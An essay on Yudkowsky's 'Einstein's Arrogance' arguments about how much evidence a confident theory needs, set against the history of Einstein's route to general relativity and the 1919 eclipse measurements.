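# Yudkowsky's "Einstein's Arrogance" and "Einstein's Speed": how little evidence a strong conclusion needs

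## The argument: finding the right theory already takes most of the evidence

*Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) and *Einstein's Speed* (2008) are blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. They defend a remark that popular accounts attribute to Albert Einstein. When a journalist asked what he would do if observations of the 1919 solar eclipse contradicted his theory of gravity, Einstein supposedly replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Historians question the wording and the occasion, but the argument does not depend on either.

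The theory was general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In this theory, mass curves space and time, and light follows the curvature, so a star whose light grazes the Sun should appear about 1.75 arcseconds out of place (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers could see stars that close to the Sun only during a total eclipse, so British expeditions went to Brazil and the island of Príncipe to photograph them during the eclipse of 1919.

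Einstein's remark is arrogant by the usual standards of science, because experiments are supposed to decide whether a theory is right. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that Einstein could not have found the right equations without already having a lot of evidence for them, and that anyone with that much evidence probably has enough to be sure.

### Odds and bits

The argument needs a little probability theory. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before some piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is how probable it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the three. In terms of odds, it reads:

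posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Bayes' rule* that taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so separate pieces of evidence can be added together. With base-2 logarithms, evidence is measured in bits. One bit doubles the odds, and n bits multiply them by 2ⁿ.

Yudkowsky (2007) worked through a lottery example in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, published the day before the first Einstein post. The lottery has 131,115,985 possible tickets and one winner. A black box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 4 to 1, or two bits. If every ticket is tested with one box, it still beeps for about 33 million losers. Ten boxes together have only about a one in a million chance of passing a given loser, but there are so many losers that well over a hundred still get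 through. If a ticket passes fourteen boxes, or 28 bits, the odds are roughly 2 to 1 in favor of its being the winner. With seventeen boxes, or 34 bits, they rise to 128 to 1.

### The argument of 2007

*Einstein's Arrogance* applies this arithmetic to theories. Suppose there are 100 million candidate theories and one is correct. A reasoner needs about 27 bits of evidence to consider the correct one more likely than not. Even a 20-bit test leaves about a hundred candidates. Being more than 99 percent sure takes about 34 bits.

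Yudkowsky argues that most of the 34 bits of evidence must come before justification, in what he calls locating the hypothesis, which means narrowing the candidates until one stands out for attention. Most people, he observes, picture the scientist having a hunch first and then collecting all 34 bits to justify it. But finding the right hypothesis by intuition still takes evidence, because intuition is a process in a brain, and a brain cannot reliably pick one target out of 100 million without information about which one it is.

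Einstein did pick the right target. So when the equations first came to him, he must have had enough evidence to locate them. Yudkowsky then asks how likely it is that he had just enough and no more. If general relativity is a "29.3-bit hypothesis", Einstein would have had to come across something like 29.5 bits in his reading to end up with a theory he could notice but not trust. The number is invented, and nobody has measured the size of the space from which Einstein chose. What matters is how quickly a surplus turns into confidence:

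| Evidence beyond even odds | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bits | 1.15 to 1 | 53% |
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 7 bits | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 bits | about a million to 1 | 99.9999% |

Going from even odds to 99 percent confidence in a theory takes 6.6 bits of evidence, however many candidate theories there are. With 100 million candidates, raising the right one to even odds takes about four fifths of the total evidence needed to reach 99 percent. With 2 to the power 100 candidates, it takes more than nine tenths.

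Whether a reasoner is likely to stop inside that narrow band depends on how much evidence arrives at once, and often a lot does. In *strong evidence is common*, Xu calculates that hearing a stranger give his name supplies roughly 24 bits about what the name is. A reasoner who receives that much evidence at once will usually skip a 6.6-bit band. Evidence about gravity may arrive more gradually. If so, everyone who finds the right theory passes through the band, and a theorist who announces a theory as soon as it stands out will do so while still inside the band.

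Yudkowsky would presumably answer that worry by pointing out that human brains use evidence inefficiently. By the time a person notices the right theory, an ideal Bayesian reasoner (an imagined one that updates exactly as probability theory requires, with no limits on computation) would long since have been certain of it. This is plausible, but it concerns how sure the ideal reasoner could have been on Einstein's evidence. How sure Einstein could be is a separate question, because he had to judge the strength of his case with the same inefficient brain. One commenter under *Einstein's Arrogance* illustrated the difficulty with numbers. If there is a 50 percent chance that Einstein's reasoning was badly biased, the theory's probability should be about 50 percent however many bits of evidence he believed he had, and the eclipse tests his judgement as much as it tests the theory.

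Yudkowsky takes up this point in *Einstein's Speed*. He grants that any charge of arrogance would have to rest on how Einstein knew he had reasoned correctly, but replies that one should not criticise people on the occasions when they turn out to be right. That is sensible advice for someone looking back to learn from good thinkers, but nobody could have used it before the eclipse.

### Where the bits came from

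The 2007 post leaves open what Einstein's evidence was. There was very little unexplained gravitational data apart from a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. *Einstein's Speed*, published on 21 May 2008, argues that the evidence lay in the other laws of physics.

In Yudkowsky's telling, which simplifies the history, Einstein started with the idea that a person in a closed room should have no way to tell how fast the room is moving. He rebuilt mechanics so that only relative speeds exist, which gave him special relativity in 1905. He then tried to do the same for acceleration. He knew that a body's resistance to being pushed (its inertial mass) always equals the mass on which gravity pulls. If gravity is a kind of inertia, and a planet follows the straightest available path through a curved space and time, this equality is no longer a coincidence. The new theory also had to agree with special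 relativity and conserve energy and momentum. Einstein spent years learning the mathematics of curvature, wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, and found that it gave the right orbit for Mercury.

In Bayesian terms, Einstein had a prior over the general character of physical laws and updated it on the laws he already knew. He could then predict the form of a law he had not seen. Someone who considered only gravitational data would think he had no basis for the equations. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists keep adding unexplained correction factors to Newton's theory until somebody unifies them into general relativity. People there would insist that no one could have reached the theory from Mercury's orbit alone.

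One reader's comment shows how far such constraints can go. It lists four assumptions that together yield Einstein's equations, with one adjustable constant: the equations hold in every coordinate system; energy and momentum are conserved locally; curvature enters only in its simplest form, without powers or derivatives; and Newton's theory is a limiting case. A reader named Tom McCabe concluded that the space of theories had been small all along. Yudkowsky answered that it became small because people had cut it down, and another reader added that the bits of evidence must have gone into choosing the geometrical framework, which was far from an obvious choice. I think Yudkowsky has the better argument, but Einstein's certainty could be no better than his grounds for the four assumptions. The third rests mainly on a taste for simplicity, and physicists have since written down many theories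 of gravity that drop the third assumption.

Yudkowsky also uses the case to separate what science as an institution should require from what one person may reasonably believe. The institution waits for a new prediction and a successful test because it can't check private reasoning, but an individual who has reasoned well can be justified in believing sooner. He warns that people are remembered for reaching an answer first, often from the least evidence, so the historical record is a poor guide to how reliable such reasoning is. He advises people to gather all the evidence they can in ordinary life. He also tells readers "Don't think this is easy" and asks them to remember the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

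### Could Einstein have been lucky?

Robin Hanson, an economist who then shared a blog with Yudkowsky, raised the most damaging objection in the comments on the first post. Most theorists believe their theory is right, and most of them are wrong. Einstein's success therefore does not show that he had good reason to be confident, since he might have arrived at his theory the same way the others did and been lucky.

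Yudkowsky replied that he had chosen Einstein because Einstein had already been "lucky" once by then. He also argued that the space of possible theories is too big for luck. People propose many wrong theories, but nowhere near quintillions for each right one. If the ratio is even ten to one, those who guessed right must have had massive evidence. In *Einstein's Speed* he repeats that pure chance cannot explain the result, because the space is so large and Einstein succeeded several times in a row.

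Suppose 1,000 theorists each guess at random among 100 million theories. The chance that at least one is right is about 1 in 100,000, so Yudkowsky is correct that blind luck is hopeless. Now suppose the theorists share knowledge that rules out all but 100 of the theories. That knowledge amounts to 20 bits of evidence, which is a lot. If each theorist picks one of the 100 at random and becomes convinced of it, about ten will be right. Those ten have no more evidence than the 990 who are wrong, so each should be only 1 percent confident, which is 6.6 bits short of even odds and more than 13 bits short of 99 percent.

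Yudkowsky's own ratio of ten wrong theories for every right one supports the same conclusion, since it implies that a typical theorist should give a finished theory about a 9 percent chance of being right. He replies that the wrong theorists mostly had bad evidence or reasoned badly, rather than just lacking a few bits of evidence. That may well be so, but theorists who reason badly seldom know it.

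The strongest part of the reply is Einstein's track record. One reader tried to calculate the probability that Einstein had sufficient evidence, given that he was right. The reader assumed that one theorist in a thousand has sufficient evidence and is then right 95 percent of the time, while all the others guess blindly among 100 million theories. The result was above 99.9 percent. If the others instead guess among 100 plausible candidates, the same calculation gives about 9 percent, and a second, independent success raises that to 90 percent. Several successes can therefore be strong evidence even when one would not be, but general relativity could not count as a success until somebody had tested it. For an observer before the eclipse, the strength of the track record depended on how many of Einstein's earlier results were comparable feats, and a person could reasonably count one or several.

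The pattern does not hold in every case. A commenter on the 2007 post pointed to George Stokes, who in 1845 proposed that moving bodies fully drag the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. His theory accounted for the experiments he knew about. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in moving water and found that the water did not add its full speed to the light's. The commenter asked what distinguished Stokes from Einstein before that measurement.

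When MinibearRex (2011) reopened the discussion on LessWrong in *SEQ RERUN: Einstein's Arrogance*, a user called JoshuaZ sorted several discoveries by whether they fit Yudkowsky's argument. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravity do, since each matched a lot of existing data almost as soon as its author had the right form. Combustion does not, because the idea that burning takes something from the air and the rival idea that it releases a substance called phlogiston had similar support at first. Chemists needed many careful weighings to decide between them. Dark matter looks similar, with physicists ruling out candidates from a long list. In fields like these, researchers spend years with enough evidence to consider a theory but too little to be confident in it, a position Yudkowsky thinks a reasoner is unlikely to be in.

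### The no alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied an inference similar to Yudkowsky's. Scientists sometimes trust an untested theory because nobody has found another that meets the same requirements. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether this is ever legitimate. They treat the number of suitable alternatives as unknown. They assume that the more alternatives there are, the more likely somebody would have found one, and the less likely the current theory is to be the one that survives. From these two premises and some independence conditions, they prove that a failure to find alternatives raises the probability that the theory fits all past and future observations. The proof needs only that the scientist is not completely certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

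Suppose, for illustration, that a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or 99, and that scientists who face 99 rivals would miss them all 20 percent of the time. The theory starts with about a 50 percent chance of being true, and a fruitless search for rivals raises that to about 83 percent. But if the problem is so hard that scientists would miss all 99 rivals 95 percent of the time, the same search raises it only to about 52 percent. Dawid and colleagues stress this weakness in their own argument. A failure to find alternatives also supports the view that the problem is too difficult for present-day science, and may support that view more strongly than it supports the theory.

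Their model incorporates Hanson's objection. They assume that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the true theory among several that fit the data, so confidence has to come from there being few such theories. They suggest estimating how few there are by checking whether similar theories in the same research programme have succeeded before. Yudkowsky reasons the same way about a person, rather than a research programme, when he appeals to Einstein's earlier successes.

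Tushar Menon criticized the paper, arguing that the effect is significant only for a contrived choice of prior probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required priors are plausible in a field with a record of success. In *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, Philippe van Basshuysen objects that the proof will not persuade an empiricist who does not already accept that something other than data can confirm a theory.

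### Objections to the Bayesian ideal

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, rejects the whole framework in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science* (2010). He was responding to Yudkowsky's posts on quantum mechanics, not those on Einstein, but his complaint applies to both. He argues that simplicity and beauty are not empirical criteria, that philosophers have trouble justifying them, and that they have often favoured the wrong theory. Readers replied that data alone never single out one theory, since anyone can invent five alternatives that make identical predictions. They concluded that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable and that scientists have always had one. This reply is sound, but it does not show that Einstein's particular sense of simplicity deserved the weight he put on it.

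A LessWrong contributor made a more technical objection in August 2025, in *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*. Yudkowsky treats Bayesian reasoning as a law that any successful thinker, including Einstein, must approximate. The contributor argues that no theorem establishes this for a problem like Einstein's, which has infinitely many possible physical laws. The standard results show that a Bayesian's beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability and don't contradict one another. It would be more useful to know that the reasoner approaches the truth as data accumulate and is calibrated, meaning that things the reasoner calls 95 percent probable happen about 95 percent of the time. In infinite spaces, a coherent Bayesian with an unlucky prior can fail to converge on the truth, and every coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, even one who is badly wrong.

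Defenders replied in the comments that coherence and calibration are both worth having, and that the ideal is a simplified model that remains useful, as Newton's physics does. The contributor accepted Bayesian methods as tools and objected only to calling them a law. *vae's shortform*, by a statistician critical of Yudkowsky's position, separately summarizes that position. The most relevant step in the summary is that Bayesian updating gives the best expected accuracy as judged by the reasoner's own prior, which does not guarantee accuracy about the world.

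The counting half of Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because it does not depend on Bayesianism. Any method that reliably picks one right answer out of 100 million has to use about 27 bits of information about the answer. The half about confidence is more open to objection, because Einstein needed a well-calibrated sense of how strong his own reasons were to know that he had 34 bits and not 20, and he could not get that from the mathematics.

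## The discovery: what evidence Einstein used and where he went wrong

Many of Einstein's letters and calculations from the years before 1915 survive, so historians can check how well he judged the strength of his own case. Yudkowsky makes three claims about those years in *Einstein's Speed*. He says Einstein had almost no experimental data except the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which is roughly right. He says that, as far as he knew, Einstein used that anomaly only at the end, which is wrong. He also says Einstein got through years of armchair reasoning without a mistake that needed further experimental evidence to correct it. He is wrong about the mistakes, but partly right that correcting them didn't require further experimental evidence.

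### Falling bodies, 1907

In 1907, while writing a review article, Einstein tried to fit gravity into special relativity. In his attempts, the acceleration of a falling body depended on its sideways speed and its internal energy. This contradicted the old observation that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, so he made it his starting point. He assumed that a laboratory accelerating steadily through empty space is physically equivalent to one at rest in a uniform gravitational field. He later called this assumption the principle of equivalence.

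In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, the historian of physics John Norton (2018) writes that the equal fall of bodies was perhaps the most significant empirical result that guided Einstein. Norton argues that in many other discoveries, new measurements already contain the theory in coded form. Nineteenth-century results on electricity and magnetism contained special relativity in this way, but there was no comparable body of results on gravity.

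Yudkowsky is therefore right that Einstein had few data about gravity, but the data were precise. The physicist Loránd Eötvös reported in 1890 that inertial and gravitational mass agree to about one part in 20 million. If they could have differed by up to 100 percent, agreement that close provides about 24 bits of evidence. Einstein could also rely on the conservation of energy and momentum, and on Newton's law of gravity, which worked for almost everything in the solar system. But the mistaken theory he published in 1913 also predicts that all bodies fall at the same rate, so Eötvös's result could not show that it was wrong.

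### Half of the deflection, 1911

A light ray crossing an accelerating laboratory follows a curved path, so by the principle of equivalence it must also curve in a gravitational field. In 1911 Einstein calculated the effect for the Sun by treating gravity as something that slows light. At a distance r from a mass M, with G as Newton's gravitational constant and c as the speed of light far away, the speed becomes

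c × (1 − GM/(c²r))

The side of a light wave nearer the Sun moves more slowly, so the wave swings towards the Sun. Adding up the turning along the whole path of a ray that grazes the Sun's edge, at radius R, gives

deflection = 2GM/(c²R)

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres and R is 696,000 kilometres, so the deflection is about 0.87 arcseconds. Einstein gave a slightly lower figure, 0.84 arcseconds, in October 1913, when he asked George Ellery Hale, an American observatory director, whether astronomers could detect the deflection without an eclipse. *Albert Einstein to George Ellery Hale* (*Physics Today*, 2005) reports the letter and Hale's answer that they could not, but that an eclipse was very promising.

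General relativity predicts twice as much:

deflection = 4GM/(c²R) = 1.75 arcseconds

The second half of the bending comes from the curvature of space. Einstein's 1911 calculation included gravity's effect on the rate of clocks but treated space as flat. In general relativity, the Sun also stretches distances near it by the same small fraction, which delays light by the same amount again and doubles the bending. Einstein's mistake in 1911 was easy to miss because he reasoned correctly from a good principle, but that principle alone gives only half the bending.

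### The draft theory, 1913

Einstein next built a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, and in 1912 he found that it violated the conservation of momentum. To fix this, he had to restrict the principle of equivalence to infinitely small regions. Einstein's later accounts, which Yudkowsky's version resembles, credit grand principles such as equivalence, but Norton finds that when one of these principles clashed with a conservation law, Einstein kept the conservation law. Norton adds that the grand principles could not have produced the theory by themselves, and that several of them failed. For instance, Einstein hoped that the other masses in the universe would fully determine a body's inertia, but in general relativity they do not.

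From the summer of 1912 Einstein worked with Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate. They described gravity by the metric, a set of quantities that fixes distances and durations around each point. They still needed field equations, which determine the metric from the matter present. According to Janssen and Renn's *Arch and scaffold* (2015), the two men wrote down very nearly the right equations in their notebook and then gave them up. In November 1915 Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had considered the equations three years earlier, without one of their terms, and had wrongly concluded that they disagreed with Newton's theory in weak fields.

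This episode fits poorly with the argument about locating a hypothesis, because Einstein had considered the right theory, or something very close to it, and rejected it. The missing term is zero in empty space, so in principle the equations of 1912 already gave the correct orbit for Mercury.

In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published other equations in what historians call the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory. These equations kept their form only in a limited range of coordinate systems. Two months later Einstein devised the "hole argument", which seemed to show that equations valid in all coordinate systems could not determine the gravitational field in a region without matter. Historians long dismissed it as an elementary confusion about coordinates. Janssen and Renn credit John Stachel, the founding editor of Einstein's collected papers, with showing that the mistake was subtler.

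### Eighteen arcseconds

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. After astronomers subtracted the pull of the other planets, about 45 arcseconds of this motion per century remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 5. General relativity adds, for each orbit,

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

where a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or 43 arcseconds in the 415 orbits of a century. The draft theory gives exactly five twelfths of that, about 18 arcseconds.

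Einstein knew this in 1913. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, reconstruct the calculation from about 50 pages of rough work that he and his friend Michele Besso produced, mostly in June of that year. The first result was 1,821 arcseconds, because Einstein and Besso had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. The two men later found the error, and correcting it brings the result down to 18 arcseconds. They also tested whether the Sun's rotation could explain the missing motion, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction.

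Einstein kept quiet about the failure and carried on with the theory. Janssen and Renn call this "perfectly rational", since explaining less than half of an anomaly is disappointing but does not refute a theory. Other bodies or dust near the Sun might have accounted for the rest. Still, the shortfall was evidence against the theory. If the uncertainty of 5 arcseconds is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error and nothing else disturbs the orbit, the observations favour a prediction of 43 arcseconds over one of 18 by about 21 bits.

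### The letter of March 1914

Nine months after the Mercury calculation, Einstein wrote to Besso that he was completely satisfied. In the translation on the American Institute of Physics page *Einstein's portrait*, he added that he did "not doubt any more the correctness of the whole system", whether or not the observation of the solar eclipse succeeded. The editors of his collected papers date the letter to about 10 March 1914 and identify its equations as a version of those he had published with Grossmann, so the system he no longer doubted was the mistaken draft theory.

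The German verb for "succeed", *gelingen*, is somewhat ambiguous, so Einstein may have meant only that he could do without the observation if clouds spoiled it, not that he would reject a contrary result. Either way, he was clearly confident. In another letter that month, he wrote that he no longer had "the slightest doubt" about the theory. He compared physicists to a louse on a lion, which sees only a small part of the animal but can be sure the rest is there. After the quotation, AIP describes his delight when astronomers confirmed the prediction, but they confirmed a different prediction, twice as large.

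Einstein's confidence rested partly on a calculation. He wanted the forces in a rotating laboratory to count as gravity, which required the metric of empty space, as described from that laboratory, to satisfy his equations. He had checked this in his manuscript with Besso and believed that it did. According to the editors' notes to one of his later letters, he had made several numerical errors, and the metric does not satisfy the equations once those errors are corrected. Einstein could not tell that this part of his case gave his theory no support.

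Erwin Freundlich, a Berlin astronomer, led an expedition to the Crimea to measure the deflection during the eclipse of 21 August 1914. Germany and Russia went to war at the beginning of the month, and the Russians arrested the party and seized its equipment, according to Astronomy's *Aug. 21, 1914* (2026). *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) reports that attempts at the eclipses of 1912 and 1918 also produced no published measurement.

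An accurate measurement in 1914 would have found about 1.75 arcseconds, double what Einstein then predicted. This would have been the situation the journalist later asked about, and the right response would have been to give up the theory. A poor measurement might have come out near 0.87 and confirmed the wrong theory.

### What brought the draft theory down

Einstein lost confidence in the draft theory over several months. In the spring of 1915 the Italian mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita found fault with one of his proofs, and Einstein had to admit that it was incomplete, as *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* describes. In September he repeated the rotation test, this time correctly, and the theory failed it. He wrote to Freundlich of a "flagrant" contradiction and was sure that his theory of Mercury's motion had the same fault. He doubted that he could find the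 mistake himself, because his mind was too deep in a rut. In October he discovered that his argument that the draft equations were the only possible ones was also fallacious.

On 28 November Einstein gave Sommerfeld three reasons for having abandoned the equations: the failure with rotation, the 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and the collapse of the uniqueness argument. *From the Berlin "ENTWURF" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I* (2012) quotes a letter he wrote a few weeks later, telling the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz that he had known about the Mercury problem earlier. Mercury was therefore one of his reasons, but probably not what prompted him to abandon the equations. He had known about the wrong figure for two years, but he found the errors in his own reasoning only in the autumn of 1915.

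In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein had taken a long detour because of the hole argument, and that the bad prediction for Mercury was among the main reasons he came back. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Part of his original claim can still be defended, because Einstein corrected his mistake without any new observations. Astronomers had known about Mercury's anomaly since 1859, and the rotation test was a calculation he could do on paper.

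### November 1915

Einstein presented four papers to the Prussian Academy in four weeks. On 4 November he returned to equations much like those he had rejected in 1912. On 11 November he extended them to all coordinate systems using a speculative hypothesis about the nature of matter. On 18 November he calculated 43 arcseconds for Mercury, reusing the methods of 1913. On 25 November he added the missing term, which made the hypothesis about matter unnecessary and left the Mercury result unchanged.

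Even his success with Mercury briefly misled Einstein. *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) points out that he took the result as striking support for the hypothesis about matter. A week later he no longer needed the hypothesis.

One false assumption had made both of his earlier predictions wrong. In 1913 he assumed that a weak, unchanging field like the Sun's affects only the part of the metric that governs time. In a January 1916 letter to Besso, printed in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he wrote that the parts governing space vary to the same order, and that this was why Mercury's motion came out so much larger than he and Besso had calculated. The spatial parts also account for the second half of the light deflection.

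Einstein now felt sure again. He told Sommerfeld that the lack of a light-bending measurement did not trouble him much, because the theory seemed "adequately secure" without it. He was right this time, and he had better evidence than in March 1914, because the theory gave the correct figure for Mercury without any adjustable constant. He had good grounds for confidence by the time of the 1919 eclipse, but they came in large part from an astronomical measurement.

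### The later record

In old age Einstein said that only a purely formal principle could have led him to the equations of general relativity. Janssen and Renn call such statements "highly misleading". In their account, he built the new equations from the draft theory, keeping most of its structure but changing its definition of the gravitational field, and he needed both physical and mathematical arguments to make sure the equations met all his requirements. They think his later version of the story served mainly to justify his search for a unified field theory, which would have joined gravity and electromagnetism. He pursued that search for some three decades, largely by mathematical reasoning, until his death in 1955, and never found a theory that worked. Yudkowsky's remark that Einstein "won several times in a row" leaves out these failures, as well as the draft theory.

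He also remained certain for reasons that have not held up well. In 1952 he told the physicist Max Born that the equations would be convincing even if light did not bend and Mercury's orbit did not shift. His reason was that they do away with the inertial system, a background that acts on matter without being acted on. Norton objects to this kind of argument because no deeper principle of nature forbids such a background, and we can learn only from experience whether one exists.

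In a 2021 LessWrong discussion of "deep knowledge", one contributor defended a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim. The contributor argued that Einstein may not have reasoned his way to the exact equations, but he found them among millions of possible formulas by checking a couple of numbers, so he must already have ruled out nearly all the alternatives. The critic in that discussion agreed that Einstein had narrowed a large space of theories to a small one, and objected only that he had not picked the right theory within it.

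This defence justifies Einstein's search but not his certainty. He still had to choose among the theories he had not ruled out, like the imagined theorists who each picked one of 100 surviving candidates, and in March 1914 he had no doubt about a theory that was wrong.

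## The 1919 eclipse: what was measured and how historians judge it

The source for Einstein's remark about feeling sorry for the good Lord is Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, not a journalist. Helbig and O'Malley, in *The border problems of science and philosophy*, describe her as a student of Einstein, Max Planck and Max von Laue who came to Australia as a refugee in 1938. She recorded the story in a manuscript dated July 1957, 38 years after the eclipse, and told it again in a book published in 1980.

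In her account, she and Einstein were reading a work critical of relativity when he took a telegram from the windowsill and handed it to her. It contained the eclipse result. He told her he had known the theory was correct, and she asked what he would have said if there had been no confirmation. A mailing-list post, *Re: Einstein, Hawking, and a myth about relativity* (2003), quotes his answer in German from her book. It ends "Die Theorie stimmt doch" ("the theory is correct all the same").

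Einstein therefore made the remark after the good news had arrived, and we have only his student's memory of the wording. He was less calm beforehand. On 12 September 1919 he wrote to Paul Ehrenfest in the Netherlands to ask whether the Dutch had heard anything from the English expeditions. In *What Is the Theory of Relativity?* (1919), an article for The Times of London that November, he said nearly the opposite of what he told his student, writing that the theory would have to be given up if a single one of its conclusions proved wrong.

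### Two expeditions, three telescopes

Arthur Eddington, director of the Cambridge Observatory, led the expedition to Príncipe, with the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham as his assistant. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich went to Sobral in northern Brazil. "Einstein's Arrogance" wrongly says that Eddington led both expeditions. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal and director of the Greenwich observatory, organised them. He had pointed out in 1917 that the eclipse of 29 May 1919 would be unusually favourable, because the Sun would stand in front of the Hyades, a cluster with many bright stars.

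The official account, *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920), lists three possible outcomes "apart from possible surprises". Starlight might not bend at all, it might bend by the 1.75 arcseconds Einstein predicted, or it might bend by half as much, 0.87 arcseconds, which the British called the Newtonian value.

Each party took an astrographic telescope, designed to photograph a wide area of sky. The Sobral party also took a smaller telescope with a 4-inch lens as a backup. All three lay flat on the ground, and a mirror turned by clockwork reflected the sky into each. The clouds cleared in time at Sobral, but Eddington had to photograph through cloud at Príncipe, and only two of his 16 plates showed enough stars to be useful.

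### Why a change of scale looks like gravity

To measure the deflection, astronomers need a second photograph of the same stars, taken at night when the Sun is in another part of the sky. They clip the two glass plates together and measure the gap between the two images of each star. These gaps are around a hundredth of a millimetre, which astronomers at the time could routinely measure.

Much of the gap has nothing to do with gravity. The plates may be off-centre or slightly rotated, and one may be slightly magnified compared with the other. For a star at position (x, y), the astronomers used the equations

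shift in x = ax + by + c + αEx

shift in y = dx + ey + f + αEy

Here c and f allow for plates that are off-centre, b and d for rotation, and a and e for a change in plate scale (the ratio of distance on the plate to angle in the sky). Ex and Ey describe the pattern of shifts that gravity should produce, and α is the deflection at the Sun's edge. Seven stars give 14 equations for seven unknowns.

The scale is the most troublesome unknown because magnification and gravity both move stars outwards from the Sun. Kennefick (2009) explains in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* that the two can be separated because gravity moves the stars nearest the Sun in the image most, while magnification moves the farthest ones most. The separation becomes unreliable when there are few stars or the images are blurred. At four solar radii from the Sun's centre, the full and half deflections differ by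 only 0.22 arcseconds. Lengthening an astrographic telescope by a fifth of a millimetre would magnify the picture by one part in 17,000, which is enough to move a star there just as far.

### The results

The 4-inch telescope at Sobral produced the best plates. Its images were sharp, and Crommelin and Davidson stayed until July to photograph the same stars at night with the same equipment. The measured deflection was 1.98 arcseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

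Eddington would have had to wait about half a year on Príncipe to do the same, so he used night plates taken earlier at Oxford. Because five stars were too few to determine both the scale and the deflection, he took the scale from photographs of a different group of stars, taken at both Oxford and Príncipe. He had thought this method too risky before the eclipse, but he defended it afterwards on the grounds that the temperature on Príncipe had varied by less than a degree between the eclipse and the night photographs.

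One step in Eddington's calculation looks circular. To correct for rotation, he first assumed a deflection midway between the two predictions, got an answer nearer the full deflection, and then repeated the correction assuming the full deflection. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody checked this by fitting his published measurements by standard least squares and also got 1.61 arcseconds.

The Sobral astrograph, which was meant to be the main instrument, went out of focus during the eclipse. The observers suspected that the Sun had heated its mirror. By July it was in focus again, although nobody had adjusted it. The Greenwich team measured these plates only in declination, the north-south direction, according to the 1920 report. (Kennefick's longer essay on the eclipse gives the east-west direction in one place and declination in another.)

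The deflection calculated from these plates depends on their scale. When the team worked out the scale from the blurred plates themselves, they got a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds and a change in scale about four times as large as the known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion could explain. If only those effects changed the scale, the deflection was 1.52 arcseconds. Dyson set the plates aside.

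| Telescope | Usable eclipse plates | Result published in 1920 (arcseconds) | Remeasured in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Príncipe astrograph | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral astrograph | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52, set aside | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

### Did the astronomers choose the data to suit Einstein?

Dyson announced on 6 November 1919 that the plates confirmed Einstein's prediction. For six decades few people questioned how he and Eddington had selected the data. Then two philosophers of science, Earman and Glymour (1980), argued in *Relativity and Eclipses* that the results confirmed the theory only if some were discarded. They saw no good reason to keep the two poor plates from Príncipe while rejecting those from the Sobral astrograph, which had recorded more stars with better images. They also pointed out that Eddington's later books never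 mentioned the rejected plates. Eddington already believed the theory, and as a Quaker and pacifist he hoped that a British test of a German theory would help reconcile the two countries' scientists.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch brought the charge to a wide audience in their 1993 book *The Golem*. In popular books and online reviews, the charge became a story about Eddington faking his results.

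In his longer essay, *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), the physicist Daniel Kennefick uses the Greenwich archives to answer the accusation against Eddington. Greenwich staff measured the Sobral plates under Dyson's supervision, and the note rejecting the astrograph appears to be in Dyson's handwriting. Eddington learned the 4-inch result by letter and replied on 3 October that he was glad of it "not only because of theory", but also because he could not reconcile his own plates with the half deflection.

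Dyson was unlikely to be biased in Einstein's favor. Before the eclipse he thought the theory "too good to be true", and he later told an American colleague that the result was contrary to his expectations. His first draft of the report averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes to get 1.83 arcseconds, very close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected that it was unjustified to combine two results that plainly disagreed, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth". The phrase shows that Eddington had made up his mind about the theory, but he was arguing against an average that supported it.

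In 2013 the philosopher Samuel Schindler defended the 1980 paper and called Kennefick's arguments "simply ineffective" against it. He has a point, because showing who rejected the plates answers the accusation about Eddington's motives but doesn't show that rejecting them was right.

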